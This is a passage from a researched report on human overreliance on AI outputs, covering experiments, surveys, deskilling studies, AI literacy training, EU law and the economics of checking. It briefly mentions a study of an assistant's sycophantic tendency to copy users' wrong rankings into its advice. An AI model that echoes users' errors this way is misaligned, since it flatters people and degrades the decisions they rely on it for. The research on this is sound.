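As errors become rarer, each one takes longer to find. Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to check a summary against the record. If one summary in 20 contains a mistake, she spends an average of 200 minutes checking for each mistake she finds, even if she never misses one. If one in 100 does, she spends nearly 17 hours. Almost every summary she checks is fine, and after a few weeks she may reasonably feel that her time is better spent on other work. The vigilance research that Bainbridge cited suggests that her attention would flag even if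 she kept checking. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the outputs of more capable systems look more convincing, so the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. People also generalise badly from a model's successes, and may expect it to be reliable on one task because it did well on another.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, one group had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the other had no time limit. The hurried group did not consult the chatbot more often, and accepted its wrong answers at about the same rate (72% against 75%). They accepted fewer of its right answers (67% against 80%), though the difference between the two groups' patterns of acceptance could be due to chance. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that time pressure made people more likely to follow a wrong answer than to correct it. People in a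 hurry rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle only 6% of the time.

A deadline can also make an accurate chatbot more valuable. Hurried people solved 33% of the puzzles without AI. Those who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. A hospital that gives its doctors four minutes per patient therefore has more to gain from accurate AI summaries, but its doctors are less likely to correct a wrong one.

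Across the three experiments, people who said they trusted AI were more strongly affected by whether it was right, while those who enjoy effortful thinking or scored well on a short reasoning test were less affected. These are correlations, and in the second experiment neither enjoyment of effortful thinking nor the reasoning score predicted who would follow the chatbot.

### Incidents and surveys

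Evidence from outside the laboratory is plentiful but weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They used three language models to classify each incident, based on its title and description, by whether people had relied on an AI system without adequate checking or supervision. All three models identified such reliance in 147 incidents (11%). The number of these incidents has grown as more organisations use AI, but their share of all incidents has stayed fairly steady.

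The models' labels are rough. One of the researchers classified 100 of the incidents without seeing those labels. The two sets of labels matched on 78 incidents, but the researcher rejected about 30% of the cases that the models had labelled as overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore use the count to describe a trend and warn against stronger claims. The count also covers all kinds of AI, not just chatbots.

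A bigger problem is that the database, like Charlotin's list of court decisions, includes only errors that someone noticed and reported. By late 2025, Charlotin's list had nearly five times as many entries as the database, though it covers only one profession. The database's entries show that overreliance does real damage, but they cannot show how common it is, because no one knows how many times people relied on AI without mishap over the same period.

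Surveys can cover everyday use of AI, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026. They came from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling addresses, which makes the results more representative than those of a poll anyone can join. Workers reported using 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworking or redoing 5%.

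Those figures measure how often people edited outputs, not whether they checked them. A worker who compares a summary with its source line by line and finds it correct changes nothing, while another who fixes the greeting on an email and sends it has edited the output without checking any facts. Only 6% of outputs went out unchanged, so most people had at least looked at the text.

Resume Now, which sells software for writing CVs, surveyed 1,012 employed US adults through the polling service Pollfish in December 2025 for its *AI Oversight Gap Report*. Some 40% said they review AI output every time, 25% most of the time, and 35% rarely or only occasionally. But 59% of the sample had never used AI tools for work, so it is unclear whose habits these figures describe. In an international survey, Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees said they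 had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, a figure that includes both people who did so once and people who never check. In the same survey, 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI.

By contrast, a SurveyMonkey (2026) poll with the broadcaster CNBC reported that workers "show no signs of overreliance". Only 6% of AI users said they turn to AI first when they face a task, while 58% said they try to work it out themselves before using it. These results are encouraging about how people start a task, but they don't show what people do when AI gives them a wrong answer. The poll also found that 56% of AI users felt more confident in their skills, but this is little reassurance because Shaw and Nave's participants felt more confident too.

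None of these polls compared what workers said with the AI outputs they accepted. A firm could make that comparison by planting errors in its staff's work, as the experimenters did, and having someone catch the errors before they reach a client.

### Does relying on AI wear away skill?

So far the harm has come from individual wrong answers. Deskilling, which Bainbridge feared in automated plants, would do slower damage. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that some deskilling is harmless. Calculators have made people slower at mental arithmetic, but calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models are less reliable, and people use them for broad skills such as writing and critical reasoning, which they also need to judge the models' answers.

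The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen while they work. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

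Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted in Healthcare in Europe, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Other specialists were more cautious. One doctor told The Hospitalist that his own detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in so small a dataset. That is a fair point about a single doctor, since each doctor in the study averaged only about 40 unassisted examinations per period. But much of that variation cancels out across all 19 doctors, and the confidence interval excludes zero.

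The more serious objection is that examinations were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The review suggests that the season, a longer-term trend or a different mix of patients might explain it. The last is a particular worry because, once a centre has the AI, the patients its doctors still examine without it may be unusual. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several factors and the association remained, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

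Patients may also benefit from the AI while it is running. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies, in which doctors detected adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without. The gain was mostly in very small growths, and AI did not significantly change the detection of advanced adenomas. A hypothetical hospital with both this 2.2-point gain when the AI is on and the Polish 6-point loss when it is off would have to use the AI in nearly three-quarters of examinations to find more adenomas overall. Deskilling matters most where the AI is sometimes unavailable, for instance because a licence has lapsed or a doctor has moved to a hospital that doesn't have it.

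Randomised experiments avoid comparing unlike groups, though the available ones are much shorter. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, some alone and some with a sidebar containing OpenAI's GPT-5, which had been given the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 73% and skipped 11%.

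A flaw in the design inflated that difference. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to leave out people who couldn't do fractions. But people with the AI could solve enough problems by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 25% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, which left more of the weaker participants in the AI group.

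The second experiment, with 667 people, replaced the hurdle with a short test before anyone saw the AI. The gap shrank from 16 points to 6 (71% against 77%). The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. The third experiment gave 201 people reading comprehension questions. The gap was wider, at 13 points (76% against 89%), and there was more skipping (8% against 1%).

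The finding that people do worse straight after losing the AI is therefore fairly solid. Liu and colleagues suggest that ten minutes of instant answers makes unaided work feel harder. Part of the result may simply reflect practice, because one group had just worked on a dozen problems while the other had watched an AI solve them. In that case, the AI group would have missed a chance to learn rather than lost some of an existing skill. Pay also did not depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to persist once the help had gone. Nobody retested them a day or a week later, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts.

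How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. The groups had done equally well on the opening test, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn. Telling everyone to ask for hints might not have the same effect.

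## Does teaching people about AI make them rely on it better?

If people accept wrong answers because they don't know how AI fails, telling them how it fails should help. Educators and lawmakers call the aim of such teaching *AI literacy*. Teaching costs little compared with rebuilding software or paying a second person to check. It also applies to uses that nobody foresaw. A hospital can build safeguards into its own summary software, but it cannot control the chatbot that a doctor consults at home about her mother's pills. She can still apply what she has learned about AI there. Teaching also leaves her free to decide that a letter to a friend needs no checking. Ibrahim and colleagues add that most people cannot interpret benchmark scores, and suggest giving them plain summaries of how well a model is likely to perform.

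Teaching about AI takes three main forms. The simplest is a standing warning on the screen, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Another is a text or course that explains how models work and why they fail. The most demanding is practice, in which people judge outputs that contain planted errors and then learn which outputs they misjudged.

### Warnings on the screen

Most people already know that generative AI can make mistakes, which is the standard warning. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does.

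Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check outputs at least sometimes. But 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which would not help a doctor spot a missing allergy. Many people who didn't check had reasons that a warning does not address. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

Kelley and colleagues also asked people to mark phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. About four people marked "Verify the results" as helpful for each one who marked it as unhelpful, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". Some respondents wanted to know how to check the results. Kelley and colleagues therefore advise companies to give specific instructions and stop repeating vague warnings.

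That is sensible advice, but the survey measured what people like to read, which may differ from what makes them careful. People also liked hearing that AI is "constantly improving", and a company acting on this preference could encourage overreliance. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI products.

Experiments offer little evidence that general warnings help people rely on AI better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements. However, *Short-term AI literacy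 intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites an experiment in which explicit reminders to verify reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

### Explaining how models fail

In October 2024, Puppart and Aru tested a short explanation of ChatGPT with 36 Estonian pupils in their final year of school. Each pupil got eight maths puzzles with screenshots of ChatGPT's answers, four right and four wrong. Before starting, 19 randomly chosen pupils spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, how it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction.

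Overall, pupils took the wrong advice 52.1% of the time. The rate was 48.7% among those who read the full text and 55.9% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those who read the full text also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a statistically significant difference.

The trial had so few pupils that it could have missed a useful effect. Puppart and Aru's averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in overreliance to a 13-point rise. The researchers suggest that any true effect is probably small, but their data can't establish that. They also excluded five pupils who had rushed through the longer text, so the group that read it may look more careful than it would in an ordinary classroom.

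The rise in rejected right answers would matter more with a more accurate AI. If the pupils' rates stayed the same with an AI that is right 950 times in 1,000, those who had read the full text would accept about 4 fewer of its 50 wrong answers but reject about 168 more of its 950 right ones. That could be worthwhile if a wrong answer might kill someone and rejecting a right one means a minute of extra reading, but for most uses it would not be.

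The result may have been disappointing because the pupils already knew the main lesson. Compared with the other group, those who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but hardly better informed about its limitations. They also spent no longer deciding whether to accept its answers.

Earlier experiments, which used simulated AI systems rather than ChatGPT, were more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite two. In one, a short text warning people that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. In the other, a five-minute lesson reduced both kinds of error. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a study in which people were better at spotting errors in three fields after reading where the AI tended to fail.

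Specific information probably helps because it tells people where to look, which a general warning does not.

A longer lesson had clearer effects in a French middle school, though on a different task. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026) studied 116 pupils in grades 8 and 9, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models work and fail. Pupils also predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

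Two days later, all 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. They accepted complete prompts about as often as the other pupils did, so the workshop doesn't seem to have made them more suspicious of prompts in general.

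Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the school timetable, so the workshop group may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The test measured whether pupils noticed an incomplete question and an inadequate reply, which is easier than spotting a false statement in an otherwise good reply. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources.

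Better prompting can improve the AI's advice as well. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people completed survival ranking tasks, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after a lesson on prompting. A lesson about the AI's tendency to agree with users made the AI less likely to copy their wrong rankings. But users' mistakes still got into its advice and made their final rankings worse.

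### Knowing about AI and judging its answers

People who know more about AI may not be better judges of their own work with it. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people answered logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. The researchers offered extra pay to anyone who accurately estimated their own performance. People did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated more. Most users entered only one prompt per question, often by copying the question into ChatGPT.

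Other studies link knowledge of AI with better reliance. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), when the chatbot was wrong, people with higher chatbot literacy were more likely to reach the right answer, while those who trusted it more were less likely to. Puppart and Aru cite a study of clinicians choosing treatments, in which those with no familiarity with machine learning were seven times as likely to side with the AI as those extremely familiar with machine learning.

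These findings can all be true, because someone can catch more of the AI's mistakes and still overestimate their final score. None of them shows that teaching people about AI would produce these effects, since people who have already learned about it may also differ from others in education, confidence or general caution.

Literacy questionnaires are also a doubtful way to tell whether a course has worked. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' self-reported knowledge and attitudes did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about language models by playing the part of one scored higher on a literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but not significantly higher on its questions about recognising AI persuasion and influence. An employer who relied on such a scale could certify staff who are no better at rejecting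 wrong answers.

Knowledge of the subject may matter as much as knowledge of AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a wrong verdict, tutors decided wrongly 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%. The two groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave only written reasoning.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

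A much longer course still left doctors vulnerable to bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

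The researchers planted errors in the recommendations that half of the physicians received for three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others, whose recommendations were all sound, scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

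That figure combines two effects, because the comparison group received correct advice. Physicians given a wrong recommendation may have been misled by it, and they also missed the help that a correct one would have given. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

The trial had no untrained group either, so it shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable but not whether the training helped. It helped only if untrained physicians would have lost more than the 14 points that trained physicians lost. To measure this, researchers would have to give both sound and faulty advice to trained and untrained physicians and compare the losses.

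### Practice with feedback

Feedback can change people's reliance within a few minutes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them. The clearest test is the third of the four experiments, with 420 students. Some students discussed the questions with a language model that argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. Some of these students received the correct answer after each conversation.

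In the fifth conversation, the model always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly. On average, students had been 95% confident in their correct answers. The table shows how often the model changed their minds.

| | Model right in the first four conversations | Model wrong in the first four conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback after each conversation** | 67% | 21% |
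| **No feedback** | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, any difference in how much students relied on the good model and the bad one could be due to chance, even though the instructions had told them that the model might not always be correct. With feedback, most students resisted the model that had repeatedly been wrong.

But feedback also made students who had seen the model proved right four times more willing to follow it when it was wrong. This bears on whether people accept a larger share of AI's errors as it improves. Other students saw only a one-line hint from the AI, with no argument. Those with feedback followed the final wrong hint 25% of the time if the earlier hints had been right and 6% if the earlier hints had been wrong. Students therefore seem to have learned how far to trust the AI, which is a different skill from finding the flaw in an argument.

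A commercial AI system is right most of the time, so feedback on its overall record would mainly encourage people to accept its answers. Useful practice has to show people where the system goes wrong. A hospital could plant omissions in summaries of old records, let doctors review the summaries, and then show them which omissions they had missed and in which types of record. Shaw and Nave's participants, who received both pay and feedback, became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

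Jones and colleagues point out that everyday feedback often comes late, is hard to interpret or never arrives. A patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis, or get worse for reasons unrelated to the AI. This is a strong argument for planting errors in training, because the trainer then knows which outputs are wrong.

It is less clear whether the benefit would last or carry over to another AI. Jones and colleagues tested students in a single session with the same adviser, so they could not measure either. A new version of the software may also fail on different cases, and doctors who had learned the old pattern would then need fresh practice. A convincing trial would train some doctors on planted errors, leave others untrained, and test both groups weeks later on new kinds of error.

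### The literacy duty in European law

The European Union made AI literacy a legal duty before most of this evidence existed. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating AI on their behalf, but it did not define a sufficient level.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop the duty on firms and to encourage AI literacy itself, together with the member states. The European Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed keeping the duty in a weaker form, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The final text largely follows Parliament's wording.

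The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the law so that, since 27 July 2026, firms have had to "support the development of AI literacy" but explicitly need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. It explains that strict obligations would not suit every type of firm and would burden smaller ones in particular. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

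One weakness is that a firm can now comply with an annual slide show that changes nobody's behaviour. But a required level of literacy would have needed a test, and the available questionnaires do not reliably predict how people use AI. Firms might have spent money raising scores that had little to do with safety. The Commission's examples could instead encourage firms to measure how many planted errors their staff catch and how many right answers they reject.

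Even a stricter Article 4 would leave out many users, because it covers only people who operate AI for a firm. A hospital must support its doctors' AI literacy but has no such duty towards patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home. Other parts of the Act, such as the rules on high-risk systems, place separate duties on firms.

### How much can education do?

Education helps most when people can act on what they learn. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent precedents can look up each case before filing. Yet fabricated precedents still appear in court filings, which suggests that knowing about the danger is not enough to make every lawyer check.

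Training helps a doctor less when she has only four minutes per patient, because it gives her no more time to read the full record. Kelley and colleagues are themselves wary of making users too responsible for accuracy.

For people who use AI in their private lives, education may be worth providing even if its effect is small, because it is cheap and they have few other protections. But it can do harm if it makes people reject good advice. Someone who has learned to distrust everything a chatbot says about medicine may ignore a correct warning to go to hospital.

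For organisations, a warning or a training certificate is a weak substitute for making a system safe to use. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The airline could correct the chatbot, but the customer had no reason to check another page unless he suspected an error.

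## When can a person check what an AI produces, and what makes the check work?

Training does not give a reviewer more time or make an error easier to find. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a paper about policing, argues that for much of the work people want general-purpose AI to do, an organisation cannot both save labour and have a real human review. Suppose an AI reads a file of witness statements and intelligence reports and writes a long analysis. An officer can check it for errors only if she already knows the correct analysis or works it out from the file, and in either case she had little need of the AI's version.

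Relins and Birks contrast this with *narrow AI*, a tool built for one task, such as judging whether two photographs show the same face. The tool gives a score with a known error rate. The officer doesn't repeat the comparison but adds information the tool doesn't have, for example that the man in the photograph was in custody that night. A general-purpose model that writes an assessment takes over the officer's part of the work, and its prose is fluent whether or not the assessment is sound.

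Relins and Birks therefore recommend that police forces choose a narrow tool wherever they can build one, and record the reason when they can't. They also call for a pause in the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have ways to evaluate it on particular police tasks and enough findings to describe how it behaves on them. An independent body would decide when the evidence was good enough, and could suspend a system later, for instance after its provider changed the model. They accept that the benefits may be real, but want the evidence first because a force will find it hard to withdraw a system once it has spent the money, promised the savings and let its staff come to depend on it.

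They also would not exempt low-stakes uses. A summary of an incident report can look like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may use it to decide whether a child needs protection.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

Relins and Birks are right when checking an output takes as much work as producing it, but checking often takes far less. A computer may be unable to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but anyone with a calculator program can multiply two proposed factors to see whether they are correct. A lawyer may spend an afternoon searching for a helpful precedent and only a minute confirming that it exists.

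Konrad and colleagues sort checks into three classes that offer different degrees of certainty. *Formal* checks apply fixed rules and give a definite answer, as when proof-checking software confirms that each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones. That answer is useful only if the check addresses the right question, and the software cannot determine whether the theorem is the one its user needed. Recomputing a total in a spreadsheet is a simpler formal check.

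*Empirical* checks compare an output with what people observe. They range from simply looking up a precedent to running a clinical trial. Konrad and colleagues also count software tests as empirical checks, because a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody tried. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written code often passed its tests but was still unfit for use.

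*Social-normative* checks apply to decisions about people's rights and opportunities, such as who gets a loan or a job. An institution has to judge whether the decision was fair, and the person affected may dispute it. A reviewer may have no single error to find. Relins and Birks describe a model that calls one ethnic group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed". Each report might look reasonable to the officer who reads it, and only someone who compared many reports, such as an auditor, would see the pattern.

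Some checks on a document take much more work than others. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026), by the physician Sam Ashoo, divides the checking of a medical answer into three steps: whether the cited sources exist and contain the claims, whether the AI has interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows and suits the patient. The same steps apply to a legal filing. Confirming that ten cited cases exist takes minutes, but confirming that the AI has read them correctly means reading ten judgments, and deciding whether they support the argument means redoing much of the legal analysis. Relins and Birks' objection applies fully to the last step but hardly at all to the first. That first step would have caught the fabricated precedents in *Mata v. Avianca*.

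Additions are also easier to check than omissions. The doctor can trace each line of a summary to the patient's record and spot any that have no basis there, but a missing allergy leaves no line to trace. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences in a study of AI-written clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. If those rates are typical, the more common kind of error is also harder to find. The doctor can still look for particular omissions, and checking the record's allergy page for the one most likely to kill this patient takes seconds.

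Checking also takes less effort when the reviewer already knows the facts. An officer who attended an incident can check a draft report of it from memory, as the woman can with her letter, but a supervisor who wasn't there can't.

Relins and Birks' category of general-purpose AI is too broad. It includes any system built on a general-purpose model, even one that only copies names and dates from free text into a form. Because that task has right answers, a police force could label a few thousand forms by hand and measure the system's error rate, much as it would for a narrow tool. The result would hold only until the provider changed the model, which supports their demand for fresh evaluation after each change but not a pause on every use.

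Their argument is strongest for long analyses of files that the reviewer hasn't read. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a paper on medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to an AI output when it is harder to corroborate, which makes the problem worse for these analyses.

### What a check is worth

Even a cheap check can be a waste of time, and an expensive one can be worth the money. A check pays if

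> error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the check

If 5% of outputs contain an error, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each missed error costs $10,000, then checking one output saves an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × $10,000 = $300. The check is therefore worth paying up to $300 for. If a missed error costs only $1,000, the check is worth $30. A ten-minute check by a doctor whose time costs $120 an hour costs $20, so at the same error and catch rates it is worth doing when a missed error would cost more than about $670.

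Organisations are most likely to overestimate the share of errors that a check catches. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and did no better when the stakes were higher. At that rate, the $300 check is worth $79. The error rate may also be lower than 5%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, found invented or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 AI responses, or 3.4%. Together, the two figures reduce the check's value to about $54. They come from different systems and clinicians, so this result only illustrates how far a check's value can fall below what its buyer assumed.

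*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that error detection succeeds only if the error is detectable and the reviewer can recognise it and has an effective way to intervene. If a doctor spots a mistake in a summary but cannot correct the copy the next ward will read, she has prevented only part of the harm.

The rule leaves out false alarms. Suppose the same reviewer rejects 5% of the correct outputs and redoing each one costs $200. This adds an average of $9.50 to the cost of each check (0.95 × 0.05 × $200), which is about 3% of the value of a check worth $300 but almost a third of the value of one worth $30.

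The result also depends on whose losses the calculation includes. A hospital that counts only its own legal costs will check less than one that counts the harm to the patient. The average loss per error also has to include rare disasters, so an estimate based on an ordinary month of minor mistakes will be much too low.

As AI makes fewer errors, each check becomes worth less. A check worth $300 when the error rate is 5% is worth $60 when the rate falls to 1%. Reviewing every output from a very accurate system may therefore make sense only where errors are very costly.

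The rule can also test Relins and Birks' case. Suppose an officer needs $400 worth of time to analyse a file, and the same to check an AI's analysis properly. The check is worth only $300, less than it costs. If 5% of the AI's analyses contain an error and each error costs $10,000, using the AI without a check costs $500 per file, more than having the officer do the work. If each error costs $1,000, unchecked use costs only $50 per file, much less than the officer's time.

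This comparison assumes that the officer never makes a mistake. If 2% of her own analyses contained an equally costly error, her work would cost $600 per file, including her time, and the unchecked AI would cost less even at $10,000 per error. To choose between them, a police force would need error rates for its officers and the AI on the same task. Relins and Birks' pause is meant to last until such evidence exists for the AI. It is reasonable to require that evidence for tasks where errors are severe and there is no cheap way to check the output.

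### Judging first, and forced pauses

A reviewer who has seen the AI's answer no longer judges the evidence independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

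One remedy is to make people think before they see the answer. Designers call devices that do this *cognitive forcing functions*. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports an early and influential test. People saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and it identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestions at once. Others had to make their own choice first and could then revise it, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some had to click a button to see it.

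When the AI was wrong, people in the three forcing groups chose its wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion at once. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. The three devices did not differ significantly from one another, so a simple delay may help about as much as deciding before seeing the suggestion.

These are large effects, but people who worked without AI found the right ingredient on the same questions 49% of the time, so forcing people to think undid less than half of the damage. Across all the questions, people with and without forcing found the right ingredient about equally often (57% and 56%). Since the forcing groups did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right (about 67% against 72%, calculated from the overall figures). A forced pause is therefore most useful where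 following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Later work on generative AI is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced questions on 214 people reviewing AI-written drafts and the plans behind them. A plan lists the steps an AI proposes to take, and people who supervise AI agents often have to approve one. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors.

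People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered changed steps accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions works best. Yet when they adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy of the four. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment gives little reason to add such questions to an office's software. Participants found doing both exercises most helpful, although the combination did not significantly reduce their errors.

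Another drawback of deciding first is that it can take much longer than in the meal experiment, where choosing an ingredient takes seconds. A doctor who must read the whole record before opening its summary has saved no time, so Relins and Birks' objection applies again. A shorter exercise might work better. Before opening the summary, she could ask the patient about allergies and note which facts would change her prescription, then look for those facts.

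### Showing sources

Designers can also make checking easier instead of making people think harder. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking was more worthwhile. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites similar benefits from explanations that are easy to understand. But an explanation can also persuade people without helping them check.

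Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the separate effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person saw chatbot answers, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot.

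| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot right** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| **Chatbot wrong** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Few remedies tested so far have done both. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit when the chatbot was wrong.

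People agreed with the bare wrong answers more often than with the bare right ones because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Comparing the columns with each other is therefore more informative than using them to estimate how gullible people are in general.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. People spent about twice as long on questions where they did click (2.1 minutes against 1.1). When the chatbot was wrong, they gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked, compared with 24.2% if they had sources but didn't click. So even when people clicked, they still got nearly two thirds of these questions wrong. People also chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

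All the sources in the experiment were real, and most were accurate and relevant. Commercial systems do not always meet that standard, and a link that nobody opens may make a false claim look better supported. A link should take the reader to the exact passage, so that checking takes seconds. Even then, the link won't reveal what the AI left out.

In the same experiment, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the chatbot's explanation contradicted itself. They accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. In the answer about Brazil, for example, the chatbot claimed that the country's share was more than two thirds, but gave population figures that put it nearer to a half. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions for readers.

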